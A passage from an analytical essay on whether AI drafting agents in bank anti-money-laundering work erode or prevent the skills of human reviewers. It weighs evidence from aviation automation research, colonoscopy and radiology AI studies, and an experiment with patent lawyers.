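A bank could turn some of this judgement into rules. A rule to compare card takings with cash whenever a draft cites business growth would have caught this draft, and even a beginner could follow it. But somebody has to foresee each bad explanation, and the next draft might attribute the money to a family loan or the sale of a van. Today's senior investigators could preserve part of what they know by writing such rules, but somebody would need similar knowledge to update them when launderers change their methods.

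Reviewers still need to check facts, because invented details may return when a bank changes its model or connects a new data source. L1 AML Bench also found many correct decisions with inadequate records. But if a bank trains reviewers only to verify figures and open links, it prepares them only for the errors that software catches best.

### Whether better models will make the skill unnecessary

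One objection is that better models will soon make these concerns out of date. O'Donoghue (2026), in *Best LLMs gets 1 in 3 financial crime risk ratings wrong*, reports on a test by Cove Labs, a firm that evaluates AI models, using 110 fraud scenarios written by experts. Fintech Brain Food's *The Benchmark Will Eat Finance* says the industry usually requires more than 90 percent of ratings to be correct before deployment. It predicts that AI developers will close the gap quickly now that they have a benchmark to aim at, as they did in coding.

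Better systems reduce errors of judgement as well as errors of fact. In KYBench, telling one model to plan its hypotheses before searching raised its score for identifying the right risks from 77.9 to 87.7 percent. *Explainable AML Triage with LLMs* reports a larger gain from giving a model access to evidence. On a scale where 1 means catching every suspicious alert with no false alarms, a model working from limited alert details scored 0.41, and the full system scored 0.62.

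A good enough agent could also make up for a weaker reviewer. Suppose an agent makes the wrong decision in 35 of 100 cases and a skilled reviewer catches 28 of them, so seven get through. If a better agent makes only five wrong decisions, fewer get through even if the reviewer has lost the skill to catch any of them.

The remaining errors may be harder to see. Developers can most easily remove mistakes that they can test for automatically, such as a wrong total. The errors left will be those that the agent, its automated checker and the developer's tests have all missed. The 24 cases that all 14 models failed suggest that using a second model as a checker would not always help. The errors may also be in cases that look easy. In the *International AI Safety Report*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) described AI capabilities as "jagged" because leading systems could excel at some hard tasks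 and fail at simpler ones.

Errors would also become rare as agents improved. A reviewer who reads 30 drafts a day would see about ten wrong decisions daily if the agent were wrong 35 percent of the time, but only about one every three days at 1 percent. The reviewer would then have less practice at spotting errors and more reason to trust the next draft, so more accurate agents could, at least in theory, make reviewers less skilled. Neither L1 AML Bench nor KYBench tested whether reviewers notice the agents' mistakes, which a bank could measure by planting known errors in test cases.

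Ahn and colleagues propose that people review only the cases in which the agent reports low confidence. In their test, that was 6.7 percent of cases, and they say the results matched those of reviewing every case by hand. This would save a lot of work if the agent's confidence reliably fell whenever it was wrong. But a draft like the phone shop's, with a simple explanation and a source for every fact, might well get a high confidence score, and then nobody would review it.

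A bank also needs skilled people to judge its agent's work. Bretton AI could score the models only because human analysts had already decided the 79 cases, and Ahn and colleagues likewise relied on experienced practitioners for their reference answers. Banks rarely learn whether a closed alert involved a crime, so they cannot check the agent's decisions against outcomes instead. If the only available reviewers had learned from the agent's drafts, they might share its mistakes, and the bank could record a falling error rate while the actual rate stayed the same.

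## What aviation shows about skills left unused

Airlines and industrial plants automated skilled work decades before banks did, and they too kept people on to supervise the machines. In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge explained why those supervisors may be unable to do the job. Most of her examples came from process plants, but researchers have since tested parts of her argument on airline pilots.

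### Bainbridge's argument

Designers automate the tasks they know how to automate and leave the rest to the operator, who usually has to watch the automatic system and take over when it goes wrong. Taking over requires controlling the plant by hand and diagnosing the fault, but the job now offers little practice at either. An experienced operator can bring the plant smoothly to a new level with a few adjustments, while an inexperienced one overshoots in both directions. Bainbridge pointed out that an experienced operator who has spent a long time monitoring may have become inexperienced again. Operators also need more skill than usual when they take over, because they mostly do so when something is wrong.

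Knowledge of how the plant behaves fades in a similar way, because people recall best what they use often. Bainbridge thought such knowledge "develops only through use and feedback about its effectiveness", so classroom teaching without practical exercises would not replace it. She described a concern that automated plants were relying on the skills of former manual operators, which later generations "cannot be expected to have". This is the same worry as never-skilling, raised some forty years before drafting agents. She also wondered how much operators would learn from displays clear enough to use without thinking, and the same question applies to a well-written case narrative.

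Having the operator call a supervisor does not solve the problem, because the supervisor's skills also fade without practice. Escalating cases to senior investigators has the same weakness if they also work from drafts. Bainbridge also expected little from making operators keep a log, since people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

### Recent practice against total experience

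*The Loss of Manual Flying Skills in Pilots of Highly Automated Airliners* (Ebbatson, 2009) reports on 66 pilots from one airline who flew a Boeing 737-300 simulator with one engine shut down. They flew without autopilot, automatic control of engine power or a flight director, a display that shows pilots how to steer. They followed radio beams towards a runway through cloud, then had to abandon the landing and climb away. None had failed the licence check just beforehand. An examiner judged that 78 percent flew to the standard the airline wanted, while the other 22 percent were tolerable but notably weaker.

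The pilots' commercial flying hours ranged from 500 to 17,900 but did not correlate significantly with any measure of how well they flew. Recent practice mattered more. Pilots who had flown more approaches by hand in the past month kept a steadier airspeed, with a correlation of −0.44 between the number of approaches and the variation in speed. (Zero would mean no relationship, and −1 a perfect inverse one.) Pilots with long experience of older, less automated aircraft used the controls somewhat more smoothly but did not fly more accurately.

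Ebbatson compared recent practice with dozens of measures, so chance may explain some of the weaker correlations. Correlations may also arise because pilots who fly well by hand choose to do it more often. Ebbatson acknowledged that a pilot's attitude could affect how often they switched the automation off. A journal article from the same doctoral research followed in 2010.

Andreas Haslbeck and Hans-Juergen Hoermann compared pilots whose practice depended largely on the routes they flew. For *Flying the Needles* (2016), a European airline picked 126 of its pilots at random, which avoided the problem of studying only volunteers. The groups differed widely in both experience and recent practice, as these averages show:

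| Group | Pilots | Total flying hours | Landings in past 30 days | Years since flight school |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short-haul first officers | 39 | 3,438 | 16.1 | 5.8 |
| Short-haul captains | 30 | 11,276 | 16.6 | 18.1 |
| Long-haul first officers | 28 | 7,204 | 2.4 | 12.2 |
| Long-haul captains | 29 | 14,969 | 3.5 | 24.4 |

Each pilot flew a simulated approach to Munich in gusty wind, with cloud down to 270 feet and without an autopilot or flight director. The long-haul pilots strayed further from the ideal path than the short-haul pilots, even though the long-haul captains had more than four times the flying hours of the short-haul first officers. A pilot's fleet predicted performance better than any other factor. Haslbeck and Hoermann concluded that recent practice was a significantly stronger predictor than total hours, hours on the same type of aircraft or time since flight school.

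The two fleets also flew different aircraft, the Airbus A320 and A340. *Stirring the Pot* (Haslbeck, Hoermann and Gontar, 2018), a second analysis of the same pilots, names this as a possible confounding factor, although Airbus designed the two aircraft to handle alike.

Both studies compared different pilots at one time rather than following the same pilots as their practice declined, so the loss of skill is a plausible inference. In *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation*, Gan and Gan (2026) reviewed evidence from several professions and found that none of it isolates the effect of a change in practice on how well people later detect errors unaided.

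### Control skills and thinking skills

Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014), in *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, tested pilots' thinking separately from their control of the aircraft. This makes their study more relevant to investigators, because steering an aircraft accurately has little in common with judging a bank account. Sixteen Boeing 747-400 pilots with an average of 17,844 flying hours volunteered for about five hours of simulator sessions.

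The pilots' control skills were mostly intact. On the way into the airport with the autopilot and flight director off, they missed 15 percent of their assigned speeds and 10 percent of their assigned altitudes. With full automation, they missed 8 percent of the speeds and 2 percent of the altitudes, and the differences were not statistically significant. Only two of the 16 pilots said they even sometimes practised with all these systems off.

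The researchers then took away the flight management computer, which tracks the aircraft along its route and displays it on a map. The pilots had to navigate by radio beacons instead, which all had learned in training but none still practised. Fifteen tuned the beacon correctly. After that, four failed to set the final course printed on their chart, seven misjudged the point at which to abandon the landing, three descended below the minimum altitude, and six flew the wrong heading as they climbed away. Only one pilot completed the exercise without any such error.

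The pilots still knew how to work the equipment. They made more serious errors when they failed to consult the chart, work out where they were and decide what had to happen next.

Casner and colleagues also secretly disabled the system that warns pilots of instrument faults, then introduced faults. When one altimeter began to lag, all 16 pilots said something was wrong, but only 11 checked it against the other altimeters. Twelve pilots, including all five who had not checked, followed the faulty altimeter until they were more than 300 feet from their assigned altitude. Many had noticed the problem but did not investigate it well enough to avoid the deviation.

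How pilots supervised the automation may also have mattered. When asked at intervals what they were thinking about, they reported thoughts unrelated to the flight 20 percent of the time with the navigation computer and 5 percent without it. Pilots whose minds wandered more made more navigation errors, with a correlation of 0.56. Casner and colleagues suggest that these pilots lost the skill because they had stopped following the flight closely when the computer was navigating. But weaker navigators may instead be more prone to distraction, in which case closer supervision might not preserve the skill.

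Seven of the pilots said they at least sometimes practised dealing with puzzling instrument readings in their airline's training. They handled the faults no better than the others, perhaps because the training covered only a few familiar failures.

Sixteen volunteers are a small sample, and nobody had tested them on the same tasks earlier in their careers. Navigating by beacon may just be harder than holding a speed. An older experiment, which Casner and colleagues recount, did test the same people before and after a break. In 1971 Mengelkoch, Adams and Gainer trained pilots to proficiency, stopped them flying for four months and tested them again. Control skills held up well if the pilots had learned them thoroughly, but their ability to recall procedures, picture the aircraft's position, do mental arithmetic and recognise abnormal situations had deteriorated significantly. Gan and Gan also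 cite a 1998 review of research on skill retention, which found that unused cognitive skills fade faster than physical ones.

### From advice to required practice

US regulators responded first with advice. After finding an increase in manual handling errors in flight data, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) issued a safety alert, *Manual Flight Operations*, in January 2013. The alert encouraged airlines to have pilots fly by hand when appropriate, because continuous use of automation does not reinforce manual skills. The European regulator, EASA (2013), issued a bulletin on the same subject.

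Three years later, the FAA could not tell whether the advice had worked. According to the U.S. Department of Transportation Office of Inspector General's *Enhanced FAA Oversight Could Reduce Hazards* (2016), the agency had no way to determine how often airline pilots flew by hand. It had not checked whether airlines had given pilots more opportunities to do so since the alert, even though it estimated that automation was in use for 90 percent of flight time.

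The auditors found the same gap in the supervisory part of the job. Only 5 of the 19 simulator training plans they reviewed specifically mentioned monitoring, which includes watching the flight path and the automated systems. FAA inspectors said they did not know how to assess monitoring beyond listening for the pilots' spoken call-outs. A bank that records only whether an analyst clicked "approve" has even less evidence of how well the analyst reviewed the case.

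Pilots can overestimate their own skills, so asking them is not a reliable substitute for testing them. In *Diminishing Skills?* (2010), Gillen had 30 airline pilots fly five basic manoeuvres without automation. They believed they were still highly skilled, but they performed below the standard for a US airline pilot's certificate on every manoeuvre. The inspector general's audit gives average scores from 2.4 to 3.2 on a five-point scale where 4 met the standard. Ebbatson's pilots were less confident, and 77 percent of them thought automation had eroded their skills.

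Some rules do require recent practice. Gan and Gan, citing the 2026 edition of the US federal regulations, report that to serve, airline pilots must have made at least three takeoffs and landings in the same type of aircraft within the past 90 days.

Nuclear reactor operators face stricter rules. To keep an active licence, they must perform the operator's duties for at least seven 8-hour shifts or five 12-hour shifts in each calendar quarter. Those who fall short must perform these duties under supervision for 40 hours before they can work independently again. Every licensed operator also takes an operating test each year, and retraining includes annual practice in handling specified abnormal events, on a simulator where necessary.

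A required minimum of practice may be too low to preserve a skill. The long-haul pilots in Haslbeck and Hoermann's study averaged between 2.4 and 3.5 landings in 30 days, or about 7 to 10 in 90 days. That is more than twice the US minimum, but they still flew less accurately than the short-haul pilots. The reactor rules add a test, which can show whether the required shifts have kept an operator competent. A bank that set a quota of cases to be worked without AI would need a test for the same reason.

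### How far the evidence applies to investigators

Casner and colleagues' findings about thinking skills are the most relevant to investigators, whose job is almost entirely thinking. After a few years of approving drafts, a senior investigator would probably still know how to find a bank statement, just as the pilots could still tune a beacon. But the investigator might no longer ask what the phone shop's card takings should look like if it really had a second branch. A reviewer might also sense something odd about the case and approve the closure anyway, as pilots remarked on the faulty altimeter but kept following it.

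However, all 16 pilots reported considerable early training in flying by hand and navigating by beacon. Casner and colleagues warn that their findings may not hold if airlines reduce that training. A junior analyst who starts with a drafting agent may never get comparable training.

The pilot studies are therefore evidence about deskilling among today's senior investigators. They provide little evidence about never-skilling, and aviation's main contribution on that subject is Bainbridge's prediction. In the position paper *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) apply her argument to AI agents and suggest that users may never develop the foundational skills needed to become experts. They present no new data on the question.

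Even when applied to senior investigators, the comparison with pilots assumes they had a reliable skill to lose. Pilots have to pass flying tests before an airline can employ them, but the experienced bank staff in Ogbeide and colleagues' experiment were no better than students at picking out the cases that had ended in conviction. If investigators' skill was weak to begin with, a drafting agent may erode less of it than the pilot studies suggest.

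Pilots also get much faster feedback than analysts. A pilot who drifts off the approach path sees a needle move within seconds and can correct the error, but an analyst who wrongly closes an alert may never find out. An hour of unaided practice would therefore probably restore less skill in a bank than in a cockpit, unless somebody who knew the answer checked the analyst's work.

Pilots also usually know when they have to take over. Those in Ebbatson's exercise knew in advance that the autopilot would be unavailable. But a bad draft may give an analyst no signal to start investigating. Bainbridge described a similar danger in industrial plants, where automatic controls can compensate for a developing fault and hide it until it is out of control. She argued that automatic systems should fail obviously.

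The lagging altimeter is a closer match for a bad draft, because it gave a false reading with no automatic warning. But the pilots had other altimeters in the cockpit to compare it with, while the analyst reviewing the draft about the phone shop has nothing to compare it with until they think to look up the card takings.

A pilot may have only seconds to respond to a failure, while an investigator can look up more records, ask a colleague or return to the case later. Bainbridge thought that people could be impressive problem solvers when they were not under time pressure, so an investigator whose skills have faded might still work out the right answer if given an hour. Banks that use agents to cut review times would take away some of that advantage.

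## What medicine shows about losing skills and never gaining them

The pilot studies compared people who had practised different amounts. Medical researchers have come closer to observing a skill change, because they have measured the same doctors before and after their clinics introduced AI. Most of this work concerns colonoscopy, in which a doctor passes a camera through the large bowel and removes growths that could turn into cancer. The usual measure of how well a doctor finds these growths is the adenoma detection rate, the share of colonoscopies in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma, a benign growth of this kind.

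Doctors cannot know what they missed in a particular patient, but a doctor who searches poorly will have a low detection rate over several hundred patients. According to Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Human-machine collaboration in colorectal cancer screening*, each one percent increase in this rate goes with a 3 percent lower risk of a cancer appearing after the examination. Detection aids are meant to raise the rate by analysing the video as the doctor works and drawing a box around anything that looks like a growth.

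### Four Polish clinics before and after AI

Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that introduced an AI detection aid in late 2021. The aid then switched on or off automatically by date, so the same doctors worked with it on some days and without it on others. The researchers compared 795 colonoscopies from the roughly three months before the change with 648 that doctors performed without AI in the three months after it. They excluded each centre's first 100 procedures after the aid arrived, while doctors were getting used to it. Each of the 19 doctors had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

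Detection without AI fell from 28.4 to 22.4 percent. The 95 percent confidence interval for the drop runs from 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points, so chance alone is unlikely to explain it, but the true drop could be trivial or very large. Adjusting for the patients' age and sex made almost no difference.

A before-and-after comparison cannot separate the effect of AI from anything else that changed at the same time. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, and the centres used the freed capacity to take more patients from their waiting lists. Procedures in the study rose from 795 in the first period to 1,382 in the second, including those with AI. The later patients may have had fewer adenomas for reasons that age and sex do not capture. The study had no comparison clinics working without AI over the same winter, and no record of how long the doctors spent looking.

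The colonoscopies performed with AI in those later months are a reason to take this possibility seriously. Budzyń and colleagues cite a randomised trial in which the same aid raised detection by about a fifth. If neither the doctors nor the patients had changed, detection with AI should have reached about 34 percent, but it was 25.3 percent, lower than the doctors' rate before they had any AI. Either a loss of skill or a group of patients with less to find could explain this.

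Budzyń and colleagues also argue that doctors this experienced were unlikely to change much in a few months, and so dismiss the idea that their skills had drifted for some unrelated reason. For the same reason, it is hard to believe that people with an average of 27.6 years' experience forgot how to recognise an adenoma in three months. A change in attention is more plausible. Budzyń and colleagues suspect that doctors who are used to an aid become less focused without it, and they cite an experiment in which doctors' eyes moved less during colonoscopy when the aid was on. In another experiment, mammogram readers detected less when they expected AI support.

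van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025), in a letter published under the same title, suggest a more favourable explanation, which they call skill reallocation. When a tool reliably takes over part of a task, people practise that part less and may put the effort into something else, such as exposing more of the bowel wall. The Polish figures leave some room for this. The number of advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, stayed at about six per hundred colonoscopies while overall detection fell. But advanced adenomas are rare enough that the study could easily have missed a modest decline. Replying in the same correspondence, Budzyń and two co-authors describe their study as hypothesis-generating.

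If the effect is real, it makes AI tools harder to test. A bank might test a drafting agent by having analysts use it on alternate days and comparing the results. If using the agent made them less careful on the days without it, the agent would look better than it was. Budzyń and colleagues think this may have happened in some of the randomised trials that favoured detection aids.

### Thirteen Norwegian doctors after AI was taken away

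A Norwegian trial published in June 2026 found no such loss. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies at three clinics. Each doctor worked without a detection aid, then with one, then without it again, aiming for at least 100 procedures in each phase. Seven of the doctors were inexperienced, having done between 100 and 1,000 colonoscopies before the trial.

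The researchers measured the share of colonoscopies in which the doctor found at least one polyp (a growth of any type) that they judged to be 5 millimetres or larger. Among the inexperienced doctors, this share rose from 31.9 percent before AI to 39.5 percent with it, then fell to 36.3 percent after the AI was removed. The experienced doctors' share hardly changed throughout.

The 36.3 percent looks as if the trainees kept more than half of what they had gained. But three of them performed only 14, 17 and 25 procedures in the last phase, and those three had found fewer polyps than the others from the start. Pedersen and colleagues published each doctor's results, which makes it possible to separate the two groups:

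| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI | Procedures after AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Six experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% | 1,045 |
| Seven inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% | 476 |
| – the four who did at least 80 in the last phase | 37.5% | 44.5% | 38.8% | 420 |
| – the three who did 25 or fewer | 24.7% | 31.5% | 17.9% | 56 |

The four doctors who completed a reasonable number of procedures performed about as well at the end as at the start. Most of the apparent improvement came from doctors who were weaker at finding polyps contributing fewer cases. The drop among the other three is based on ten colonoscopies with a polyp, too few to judge their skill.

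Pedersen and colleagues' own analysis, which allows for differences between doctors, also found no significant change between the first and last phases. The odds ratio was 1.03 (1 means no change), with an interval from 0.79 to 1.34. For a group that started at 31.9 percent, that range runs from a loss of about five percentage points to a gain of about seven. A large loss among trainees is therefore unlikely, but the trial could not have detected a small one.

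The trainees' procedures in the last phase came, on average, 17 months after those in the first, so ordinary learning could also have hidden some harm caused by the AI. However, Pedersen and colleagues cite a study in which trainees' detection stopped improving after their first 300 colonoscopies. The trainees also saw fewer people with inflammatory bowel disease in the last phase, which should have raised their results somewhat, because doctors find fewer polyps in these patients.

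### Why the two studies may disagree

The difference in timing may matter most. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days when the researchers measured their unaided work, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss may fade once doctors stop using AI. That would fit a lapse of attention better than a lost ability, since doctors could start looking carefully again without relearning anything. Bank investigators with a drafting agent would be like the Polish doctors, because they would use the agent every day and work without it only during an outage or a test.

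The two studies also counted different things. The Polish study included adenomas of any size, confirmed by pathologists, while the Norwegian doctors estimated the size of each polyp by eye and ignored the smallest. If people who rely on an aid mainly start to overlook tiny growths, only the Polish measure would show it. The number of advanced adenomas in Poland stayed steady, which is consistent with people mainly missing tiny growths.

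The experienced Norwegian doctors may also have relied too little on the aid to become dependent on it. It did not improve their results while they were using it, and Pedersen and colleagues think some may have been unenthusiastic about it. With 19 doctors in one study and 13 in the other, a few individuals could have changed either result.

Longer follow-up has not settled the matter. Pedersen and colleagues describe a study by Okumura and colleagues in which doctors' detection of adenomas without AI held steady over three years of using it, and doctors who were already good at finding them improved faster. An editorial, *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, calls that result reassuring, but many things besides AI can change a doctor's skill in three years. In *Augmentation or erosion?*, a critical review of AI in clinical reasoning, Sánchez (2026) classes the Polish finding as a signal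 that needs testing, which seems right because it comes from a single study open to other explanations.

### Doctors who trained with AI from the start

These doctors' results can't show whether AI prevents people from acquiring a skill, because even the Norwegian trainees had performed at least 100 colonoscopies before the trial. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) comes closer. It compares three Polish doctors who had trained with a detection aid to three who had trained without one. All six had completed at least 500 supervised colonoscopies. The researchers examined the first 1,000 procedures each doctor performed without AI after training.

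The doctors trained with AI found adenomas in 35.5 percent of patients, against 30.3 percent for the others, and sessile lesions, which are flatter and easier to miss, in 12.5 percent against 7.1 percent. They also seem to have spent about a minute longer inspecting the bowel, although inspection times were missing for 38 percent of patients. Orzeszko and colleagues suggest that the aid's frequent alerts taught trainees to look thoroughly. Even false alarms may have helped, because trainees had to look again at each one and decide whether it was really a growth.

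This result is the opposite of never-skilling, but it is based on six doctors. The reported interval, a difference of 2.9 to 7.6 percentage points, comes from comparing 3,000 patients with another 3,000, as if each patient were an independent test of the training method. But the study really compares three doctors with three others. Orzeszko and colleagues cite research in which trainees' detection rates ranged from 14 to 36 percent, so one unusually careful doctor in the AI group could account for much of the gap. The doctors also had different mentors, all worked at one centre, and nobody had recorded how well they detected adenomas during training.

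Many more studies have measured trainees while they were using AI. Bernhofer, Prosenz and colleagues (2025), in *The impact of artificial intelligence on the adenoma detection rate*, report that trainees using an AI aid at an Austrian hospital found adenomas in 42.9 percent of patients. That was twice the 21.5 percent found by earlier trainees without the aid, and about the same as the rate for experts using it. In a randomised trial described in *Artificial Intelligence in Digestive Endoscopy Training*, trainees with an aid had a detection rate 13 percentage points higher than those without, and beginners gained the most in relative terms. *Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Colonoscopy Improves Adenoma Detection by Trainee and Less-Experienced Endoscopists* pools randomised trials of the same kind.

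These results are good for patients, but they measure performance with the aid, not learning. Bernhofer and colleagues nevertheless suggest that AI might let trainees work without constant direct supervision at an early stage. A bank could be tempted to reduce supervision too when a junior analyst's narratives start to read like a senior investigator's. It would then be basing that decision on work the agent partly wrote, and withdrawing the senior's corrections, which are one of the few sources of feedback juniors have.

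Radiology research has the same gap. *Impact of AI on Breast Cancer Detection Rates in Mammography by Radiologists*, a study from Singapore, found that junior residents (doctors training in the specialty) detected 56.9 percent of cancers without AI and 61.6 percent with it. Senior residents improved from 55.4 to 64.1 percent, while consultants' results did not change significantly. In *Upskilling or deskilling?* (Savardi, Signoroni and colleagues, 2025), eight residents scored lung damage on 150 chest X-rays with no AI, with AI on request and with AI built into their usual software. This study also compares ways of working, and does not follow residents for long enough to show how AI affects their training.

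One small radiology experiment did test people after training. The review *Artificial intelligence in radiology education* describes 12 residents who learned to classify breast ultrasound images by studying alone, with a computer diagnosis tool, or with an expert in the room. Those who studied alone scored 38 on average, those with the tool 52 and those with the expert 54. The review concludes that such tools can approach the effectiveness of expert teaching. Twelve people is a small sample for that conclusion, but the experiment does suggest that a computer's answers can teach when people use them in order to learn, as these residents did, with no patients waiting for a diagnosis.

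### The case for never-skilling

The best-known argument that never-skilling threatens medical trainees appeared in *Nature Medicine* in May 2026. Ke and colleagues based it on learning theory and early findings from outside medicine, and they acknowledge that "direct evidence from medical training is absent" (quoted in Duke AI Health's *AI Health Roundup*, 2026). *AI as Teammate* (2026), published three months later, describes their account as a conceptual model and also found no direct evidence from clinical trainees.

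*Charting a Course for AI in Medical Education* (Cottingham, 2026) summarises three ways that Ke and colleagues propose the harm could happen. Students who get answers from AI may never need to develop clinical reasoning. They may not learn when to trust an output and when to check it. They may also lose the habit of monitoring their own thinking and noticing when they are unsure. All three are plausible in a junior analyst. An analyst who had never tested a shop's story against its card takings might not know how to do it, might not see that this draft needed it, and might feel no doubt when approving the closure.

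A plausible mechanism does not show how common or serious the harm is. Part of the theory could also support giving beginners AI help. According to *Rethinking AI in clinical decision support*, Ke and colleagues draw on the expertise reversal effect, the finding that guidance which helps a beginner can become useless or disruptive once the learner has a good mental model of the subject. That is a reason to reduce help as people improve, but taken alone it suggests that beginners benefit most from guidance. The case for keeping AI away from them depends on a further claim, that AI answers replace the learner's thinking instead of guiding it.

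Ke and colleagues propose that students show they can reason independently before they use AI as a clinical tool. Students would then practise finding and correcting its errors, and only later learn to work with it on real problems. *AI as Teammate* argues for applying such a rule to each task separately, because a learner may be ready to use AI for one task and still need to practise another without it. In a bank, a junior investigator might be ready to review AI drafts about unusual salary payments well before drafts about trading companies.

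The *Nature Medicine* article also separates never-skilling from mis-skilling, in which trainees learn the AI's mistakes as facts. Mis-skilling may be the more immediate danger in a bank. A junior who approves 50 drafts that attribute rising cash deposits to business growth, and never hears that any of them was wrong, may learn to accept that explanation and apply it with confidence. *Rethinking AI in clinical decision support* adds that mis-skilling can happen at any stage of a career, so senior investigators are also at risk.

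### Detection aids and drafting agents

How much of the medical evidence applies to investigators depends mainly on how much of the job the AI does. A detection aid helps with one part of a colonoscopy, while a drafting agent completes the whole first pass of a case.

| | Colonoscopy with a detection aid | Alert with a drafting agent |
|---|---|---|
| Gathering the evidence | The doctor steers the camera and exposes the bowel wall | The agent chooses and fetches the records |
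| What the AI produces | A box around a possible growth | An explanation, a recommendation and a narrative |
| When the person sees it | During the search | Before any search of their own |
| What is left for the person | Looking everywhere, judging each box, removing growths | Reading, checking and approving |
| Later check | A pathologist examines the tissue | Usually none if the analyst closes the alert |

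The AI-trained doctors that Orzeszko and colleagues studied performed every colonoscopy themselves, under supervision, while software highlighted areas on the screen. A junior analyst's work with a drafting agent is more like reviewing a report, with a few selected pictures, from a colonoscopy that a machine performed. A trainee who had approved 500 such reports would not have had the training those doctors received.

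A bank could build a tool closer to a detection aid. As an analyst worked through the phone shop's records, the software might highlight that card takings had stayed flat while cash deposits rose, and leave the analyst to decide what that meant. The encouraging results from colonoscopy training support tools of this sort, but they are very weak evidence that juniors will learn from finished drafts.

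The Polish result might carry over to investigators more easily. If doctors searched less carefully after three months with a tool that only draws boxes, investigators who have handed over the search, the explanation and the writing could lose more skill. But the effect on doctors may not be real. The work also differs, because spotting a small growth on a moving video takes constant attention, while an investigator who loses concentration can go back to the bank statement.

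Medical reasoning has more in common with writing a case narrative than polyp detection does, but the evidence on it is thinner and less encouraging. Sánchez found that AI improved doctors' results in narrow detection tasks but not in open-ended diagnosis. The review identified only one randomised trial of open-ended diagnosis, in which doctors with access to GPT-4 scored 76 percent on written cases and those without it scored 74. The model alone scored 92. A bank therefore cannot assume that an analyst and an agent together will do as well as the better of the two. The trial did not test whether using the model changed how the doctors later reasoned without it.

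Medicine also has ways of finding out when people or machines have missed something. In a large Swedish trial that Sánchez reviews, AI support cut the work of reading mammograms by 44 percent and raised cancer detection from 5.0 to 6.4 per thousand women. The service improved even though staff read less and so presumably got less practice. The researchers could check for missed cancers by counting those that appeared between screening rounds, which were no more common with AI. Banks have no comparable count of wrongly closed alerts.

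## What happens to novices who work from AI drafts

*Does AI Assistance Enhance or Erode Expertise?* (Autor, Rodchenko and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which patent lawyers used an AI drafting tool for three months and were then tested on how well they could correct a draft without it. This is probably the closest experiment yet to a junior analyst working with a drafting agent, because drafting a patent application resembles writing a case narrative. A junior lawyer turns an inventor's notes into a long written argument, and one careless word can weaken the patent years later.

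### Patent lawyers after three months with an AI tool

The 133 lawyers worked at 11 US firms that draft patents for Google, which built the tool. *Google과 NBER이 공개한 특허변호사 133명과 AI의 협업 실험 결과* (Park, 2026), a Korean summary of the paper, reports that the researchers randomly assigned 90 of them to use the tool and the other 43 to work without it. After about 10 days and again after about 90 days, each lawyer drafted part of an application for a fictional invention, and only the AI group could use the tool.

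For the final test, everyone worked without AI. They had to correct an AI-written patent draft full of errors of substance and style, and comment on its strengths and weaknesses. A junior analyst needs to do much the same with an agent's case narrative. Lawyers at a separate firm marked all the work without knowing who had used AI.

AI raised the quality of the drafts by 0.34 standard deviations after 10 days, enough to move a typical lawyer up more than 10 places in a ranking of 100, and by 0.38 after 90 days. Juniors (lawyers with less than seven years' experience) gained more than seniors. But on the unaided review, seniors who had used AI scored 0.45 standard deviations higher than seniors who had not, while juniors showed no gain on average. Autor, an economist at MIT, called AI "a performance equalizer, but a skill-disequalizer" (Lichtenberg, 2026, *The economist behind the 'China shock'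 says AI is a paradoxical 'skill-disequalizer'*).

The juniors who used AI may have learned as much as those who did not, even though the trial found no gain from the tool. The researchers compared the two groups, and both kept practising law for the three months. If the juniors without AI improved from 50 marks to 60 and those with AI did the same, the tool's effect would be zero even though everyone had learned. If AI had caused never-skilling, the juniors who used it might have reached only 52. The trial found no sign of such a shortfall on average.

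The average may hide differences among juniors, however. Autor and Rodchenko write in Google Research's *Does better work always mean better workers?* that juniors who had used AI got more high scores and also more low ones. According to Yao's *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026), the researchers think AI sped up learning for some juniors and replaced it for others. If the same happened in a bank, some juniors could fall behind while the team's average looked fine, and nobody could tell which ones from their case narratives.

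Only 24 juniors completed the unaided review, though, and only seven of them had worked without AI. By a rough calculation, the margin of error for juniors is about 0.9 standard deviations either way, so the trial could have missed a large loss or a large gain. The margin for the 67 seniors is about 0.5, so even their advantage is uncertain. An analysis that accounts for differences between firms could narrow these margins, but probably not enough to show that seniors learn more from AI than juniors do.

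The test may also have favoured senior patent lawyers because, as Park notes, it resembled the reviewing they normally do without AI. Juniors may have become better at drafting instead, but nobody tested whether they could draft without the tool. Autor (2025) planned in the trial's registration, *AI & Expertise research with patent lawyers*, for participants to review drafts in both rounds, but they did so only in the second. The researchers could therefore compare the two groups but not measure how much each lawyer had improved.

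The lawyers had more to do with this tool than they would have had with a drafting agent. They could ask it to rewrite a sentence, add a passage at a chosen point, comment on their text or look for inconsistencies. A junior analyst who receives a finished case gets less practice than the lawyers did, so the lack of an average loss of skill among them should reassure banks only a little.

Google paid for the trial and employed six of its seven authors. It had no obvious interest in finding that its tool did not improve juniors' unaided skill, so that result is easier to trust than the finding that drafts improved.

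### Taking the help away

Several shorter experiments did find losses. Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, recruited 1,222 people for three experiments on fractions and reading. In the first, one group worked through 12 fraction problems with an AI assistant that already had the answers. The researchers then removed the assistant without warning and set three more problems. The people who had used AI solved 57 percent of these and skipped 20 percent, while those who had worked alone solved 74 percent and skipped 11 percent.

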